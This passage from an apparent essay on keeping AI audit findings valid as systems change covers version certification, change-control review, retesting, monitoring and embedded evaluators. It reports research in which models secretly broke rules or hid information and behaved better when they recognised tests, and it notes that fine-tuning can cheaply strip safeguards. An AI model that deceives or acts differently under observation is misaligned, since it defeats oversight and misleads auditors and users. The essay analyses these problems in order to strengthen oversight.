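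Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They gave models opportunities for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that some of the improvement appeared only in tests.

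An update can therefore improve a model's score without improving the model. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of ordinary conversations but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests, the auditor measures a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If an update then raises the share of tests it recognises to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%. The auditor would report that misbehaviour had fallen by a third, although users would still encounter it in 5% of ordinary conversations.

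### Harm that nobody can restate

A company that discovers it overstated last year's profit can publish the correct figure. Investors may already have lost money, but courts can calculate the loss and order someone to repay it. If a model has helped someone make a weapon, or leaked patients' records, correcting its certificate will not undo the harm.

Withdrawing an AI certificate is of limited use unless somebody also acts on the system. OpenAI could bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

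The developer and its auditor should agree in advance what will happen if the auditor withdraws a finding. The developer might promise to return to the last certified version within 24 hours, or explain publicly why it has not. To stay independent, the auditor should let a regulator or the developer's board order the return.

### How long a finding lasts

Suppose each of the hypothetical developer's 24 yearly changes has a 2% chance of overturning a particular finding, such as that a filter stops nearly all requests for help with bioweapons. If the changes are independent of one another, the finding survives:

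- a quarter, or six changes, with probability 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89;
- a year, or 24 changes, with probability 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62.

A yearly certificate would thus have a 38% chance of going wrong before its renewal, although any single change would look fairly safe.

The 2% risk per change is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. The probability that the finding would still hold at the end of the year is 0.79 with a 1% risk and 0.29 with a 5% risk. Nobody has published the records needed to estimate the true rate. Auditors could start collecting them by noting which changes overturned which findings.

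Some changes are also much riskier than others. Suppose 23 of the changes each have a 1% chance of overturning the finding, and the other, which introduces a new model, has a 25% chance. The average is still 2%, and the probability that the finding holds for the whole year barely changes, to 0.60. But the probability that it holds through an ordinary quarter is 0.94, compared with only 0.71 for the quarter with the new model. An auditor who knew which change was riskiest would want to examine it straight away.

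Changes are also unlikely to be independent. With 24 changes a year, each with a 0.02 probability of overturning the finding, the finding's chance of surviving the year depends on how the changes are related. It is 0.98 if one flaw in the developer's testing means that either every change overturns the finding or none does, and 1 − 24 × 0.02 = 0.52 if no two changes can both overturn it. Changes that are harmless separately may also do damage together, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

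The calculation also leaves out what users learn to do with the model, and it assumes that the original finding was right. An auditor can be wrong from the start, as PwC was in its report on Nvidia's controls. If there were a 10% chance of that, the probability that the finding is correct at the end of the year would fall from 0.62 to about 0.55.

### Certifying one version

The simplest remedy is to certify only one version of the system. The auditor can record digital fingerprints of the weights, instructions, filters and other settings, which are short codes that would change if anyone altered them. Anyone with access to the developer's computers could then check whether the system in use was the one the auditor had examined.

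The claim would be accurate but soon out of date. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's research. If the hypothetical auditor took that long, the developer would change the model about five times before the audit was finished. Business customers could stay on the certified version, and several developers already let them choose a model version by its release date. But they would miss later security fixes, so the certificate would encourage them to keep using an older and possibly less safe system.

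A fingerprint of the weights alone could also give false comfort. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts for about 16 hours. According to xAI, the cause was an update to the software and instructions around the chatbot, not the underlying model, so the weights would have matched their fingerprint throughout.

Most readers will not check fingerprints. A hospital manager who saw "certified" on a supplier's website would assume the certificate covered the product on sale. The certificate should therefore appear inside the product, where the developer's software can remove it as soon as the version changes.

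### Auditing the way changes are made

The auditor could instead examine how the developer makes changes. It would check who can alter the model, which tests the developer runs before a change, who can stop a release and whether staff follow the procedure. A good process can cover all 24 changes, including those the developer has not yet planned.

Financial auditors already do something similar with software. For example, an auditor can test an interest-calculation program once and use the result as a baseline. The PCAOB standard lets the auditor rely on that test in later years after confirming that the program has not changed and that the company still controls who can change it. The method suits stable programs with reliable records of changes. The auditor must also consider the data the program uses, because a correct program will still give the wrong answer if someone has altered its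 table of interest rates. After a while, the auditor tests the program again and sets a new baseline.

This method would work for some parts of an AI system, such as the check on a user's age and the software that records conversations. An auditor could rely on last year's test of the age check, but would have to test the model again. The developer keeps changing the model, and because its behaviour comes from billions of weights, a small change can have effects that nobody thought to look for.

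A sound process can also approve a bad change. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update, but did not test for the problem. An auditor of the process would need to ask how the developer adds new tests, and what happens when experienced testers have doubts they cannot put into numbers. The auditor also should not accept a lack of accidents as proof that the process works. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot infer that a control works merely from finding no errors in the accounts.

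A process certificate also makes the rules on wording harder to apply, because it provides even less evidence than a model test about whether a particular version is safe. Many readers will overlook that. The developer could advertise a certified change process next to a model that no outsider has ever tested.

### Deciding which changes need a new audit

Examining every change fully would be too expensive, so legislators need a rule for choosing the important ones. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a company makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which is a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the start do not count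 as substantial modifications.

The trigger for reassessment matters because a notified body's certificate can last for four or five years. If a system changes 24 times a year and each change has a 2% chance of invalidating a finding, the finding has only a 14% chance of still holding after four years. The weakness is that a company must judge whether a change affects compliance in order to decide whether it needs the assessment that would answer that question. New York City let employers decide whether its law on hiring tools applied to them, and when an audit was missing, outsiders could not tell whether the employer had broken the law.

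A maker of medical software can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For instance, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The maker would need to submit a new application to change the program to look for tumours.

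This is the better model, because the regulator sets the limits before the company has a finished update it wants to sell. It works well for a device with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that no plan could list every behaviour a change might affect. The hypothetical developer could still promise to repeat its bioweapons test before each change and seek a new review if the score rose above 20%. It could not have set a limit for flattery, though, until someone had thought to test for it.

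The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, though it is a tempting trigger for recertification because it is easy to measure. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That training would have used too little computing power to trigger recertification under a rule based on compute.

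A developer could also divide a large change into several small ones, much as some companies recorded errors just below the materiality threshold. Financial auditors respond by adding the errors together. Similarly, AI auditors should compare the current system with the last one they audited, not just with last month's version. Urgent safety fixes need an exception, since waiting for a review may leave a dangerous fault in place. The auditor could examine these fixes afterwards.

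Deciding whether a change is major is harder because both the developer and the auditor have money at stake. If each extra review cost $1 million, the developer would gain by calling a change minor and the auditor would gain by calling it major, so neither should decide alone. They could agree before the year begins that a finding lapses if the developer releases a new model, connects a new kind of tool or relaxes a named safeguard. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds.

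### Retesting on a schedule

Testing on a fixed schedule avoids arguments about which changes matter. Desai notes that AIUC-1, AIUC's certification for AI agents, requires new tests every quarter.

Retesting shortens the time for which readers rely on a false finding, though it does not stop changes from making findings false. Under the 2% assumption, the hypothetical developer's yearly certificate would have about an 80% chance of still being correct on a random day. If the auditor renewed it every quarter and corrected any finding that had failed, the chance would be about 95%.

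A predictable schedule is easy to exploit. The developer could release a risky change the day after a test, and it would go untested for three months. Its engineers might also train the model on material that resembles last quarter's questions, even without meaning to cheat. The auditor should keep some questions secret and change others each time. It should also arrive unannounced for at least some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

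More tests also make the auditor more dependent on the developer. Three extra rounds at $1 million each would raise the developer's payments to $9 million and the auditor's revenue to $53 million. The developer's share of that revenue would rise from 12% to 17%, above the IESBA's 15% threshold. Thorough retesting can therefore conflict with limits on fees, and using a different auditor for some of the tests would ease the problem.

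Some retests can be narrow. In 2005 the PCAOB adopted *Auditing Standard No. 4* for companies that wanted to show they had fixed a material weakness. *PCAOB’s AS No. 4* (2005), a post on DealLawyers.com, explains that the company does not have to wait for its next annual audit. The auditor can give an opinion partway through the year, after testing only the controls that managers say have solved the problem. Similarly, a developer that had repaired a bioweapons filter could request a test of only that filter and replace one finding without renewing the whole certificate. The auditor should also check that the repair had not damaged anything else, which is a bigger risk with a model than with a financial control such as a signature on an invoice.

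### Monitoring the system every day

The auditor could also use software to monitor the system continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose this for things that change quickly, such as how the model responds to requests and whether someone has altered its settings. Slower-changing matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, would get occasional in-depth reviews, and new releases or serious incidents would trigger extra ones. This combination makes sense because auditors don't need to interview directors every day, but if they relied on yearly interviews alone, they could miss that someone had switched off a filter.

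Some monitoring takes little effort. With the developer's general permission, the auditor could open ordinary customer accounts without identifying itself and ask the model the same questions every day. The model would be less likely to treat these questions as tests if they resembled normal requests. If the answers suddenly changed, the auditor would know to look more closely, even if the developer had not announced an update.

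Alarms create work, though. If a daily check of one type of behaviour has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the auditor will investigate about four false alarms a year, which is manageable. With 200 such checks there would be about 730 a year, or two a day, and staff would soon start dismissing them. Making the checks less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the auditor would also miss more real changes.

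The monitoring system can fail as well. A developer might change the format of its records and accidentally leave the auditor's software reading an empty file, which would raise no alarms. The auditor should plant a known fault from time to time and check whether the system detects it. Complete monitoring inside a company belongs to the higher AI Assurance Levels.

Constant monitoring can also make an auditor part of the safety system it is supposed to judge. If the developer's engineers come to rely on the auditor's alarms, they may stop maintaining their own, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work, a new form of the self-review threat. The simplest protection is to require the developer to run its own monitoring, and to count it as the developer's failing if the auditor repeatedly notices problems first.

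### Putting auditors inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. An evaluator who works inside the company, as METR's team now does at Anthropic, can question an engineer who looks uncomfortable, which software cannot do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement.

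Apollo gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst losses of control could happen then. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And models may recognise the tests. Apollo says final tests could not have caught incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

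In OpenAI's first attempt, the details fell far short of the idea. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models in training, testing and internal use try to subvert efforts to align or control them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed OpenAI's decision to let evaluators in without being forced to.

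By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what Apollo could examine. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Other researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

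OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, people might have taken Apollo's presence at OpenAI as evidence of a thorough inspection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests avoiding such disputes by organising the work around specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. A contract could then list the evidence needed for each claim before the evaluator starts work.

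Embedded auditors also face the familiarity threat every working day. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it difficult to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo said that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors learn what to look for through the same close contact that might soften their judgement.

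Bank supervision gives their warning some support. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks. One employee told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

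Rotation rules from finance would be too slow to prevent this. An audit partner who spends six weeks a year with a client takes five years to accumulate 30 weeks there, while an embedded evaluator does so in about seven months. Replacing half the team every six months would limit each person's stay to a year while keeping someone who knows the company. The person who signs the report should work elsewhere and have the authority to reject the embedded team's conclusions.

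Embedded auditors will also be tempted to help fix the problems they find, which raises the self-review threat again. They should report a faulty test promptly and leave the developer to design the fix, even though this may feel unfriendly when everyone involved wants a safe model.

### Finding the version that caused a harm

After an incident, a court can hardly decide whether an auditor's certificate covered the harm until investigators establish which version of the system was responsible. A criminal who used the hypothetical developer's model for 90 days while planning a cyberattack would have used about six versions, of which perhaps only one would have been certified. Developers also release updates to some users before others, so two people asking the same question at the same moment may get answers from different versions.

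The developer should label every answer in its records with a version number that covers the instructions, filters and tools as well as the weights. It should also keep each version in working order. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes in a common format, so storing a year's 24 versions would take 48 terabytes and cost roughly $1,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Protecting the copies from theft would cost much more, and the developer would have to balance keeping detailed records of users' conversations against protecting their privacy.

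Rerunning the old version may still not show whether it gave a particular answer, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, investigators who try 1,000 times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. So failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the model never gave it. A record made at the time is much better evidence, and courts could reasonably draw conclusions against a developer that failed to keep one.

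An auditor that certified one version of a system can defend itself by saying that it never saw the others. That defence would be harder to use if the auditor had certified the developer's change process and the process let a dangerous change through, because the certificate gave people a reason to trust versions the auditor did not examine.
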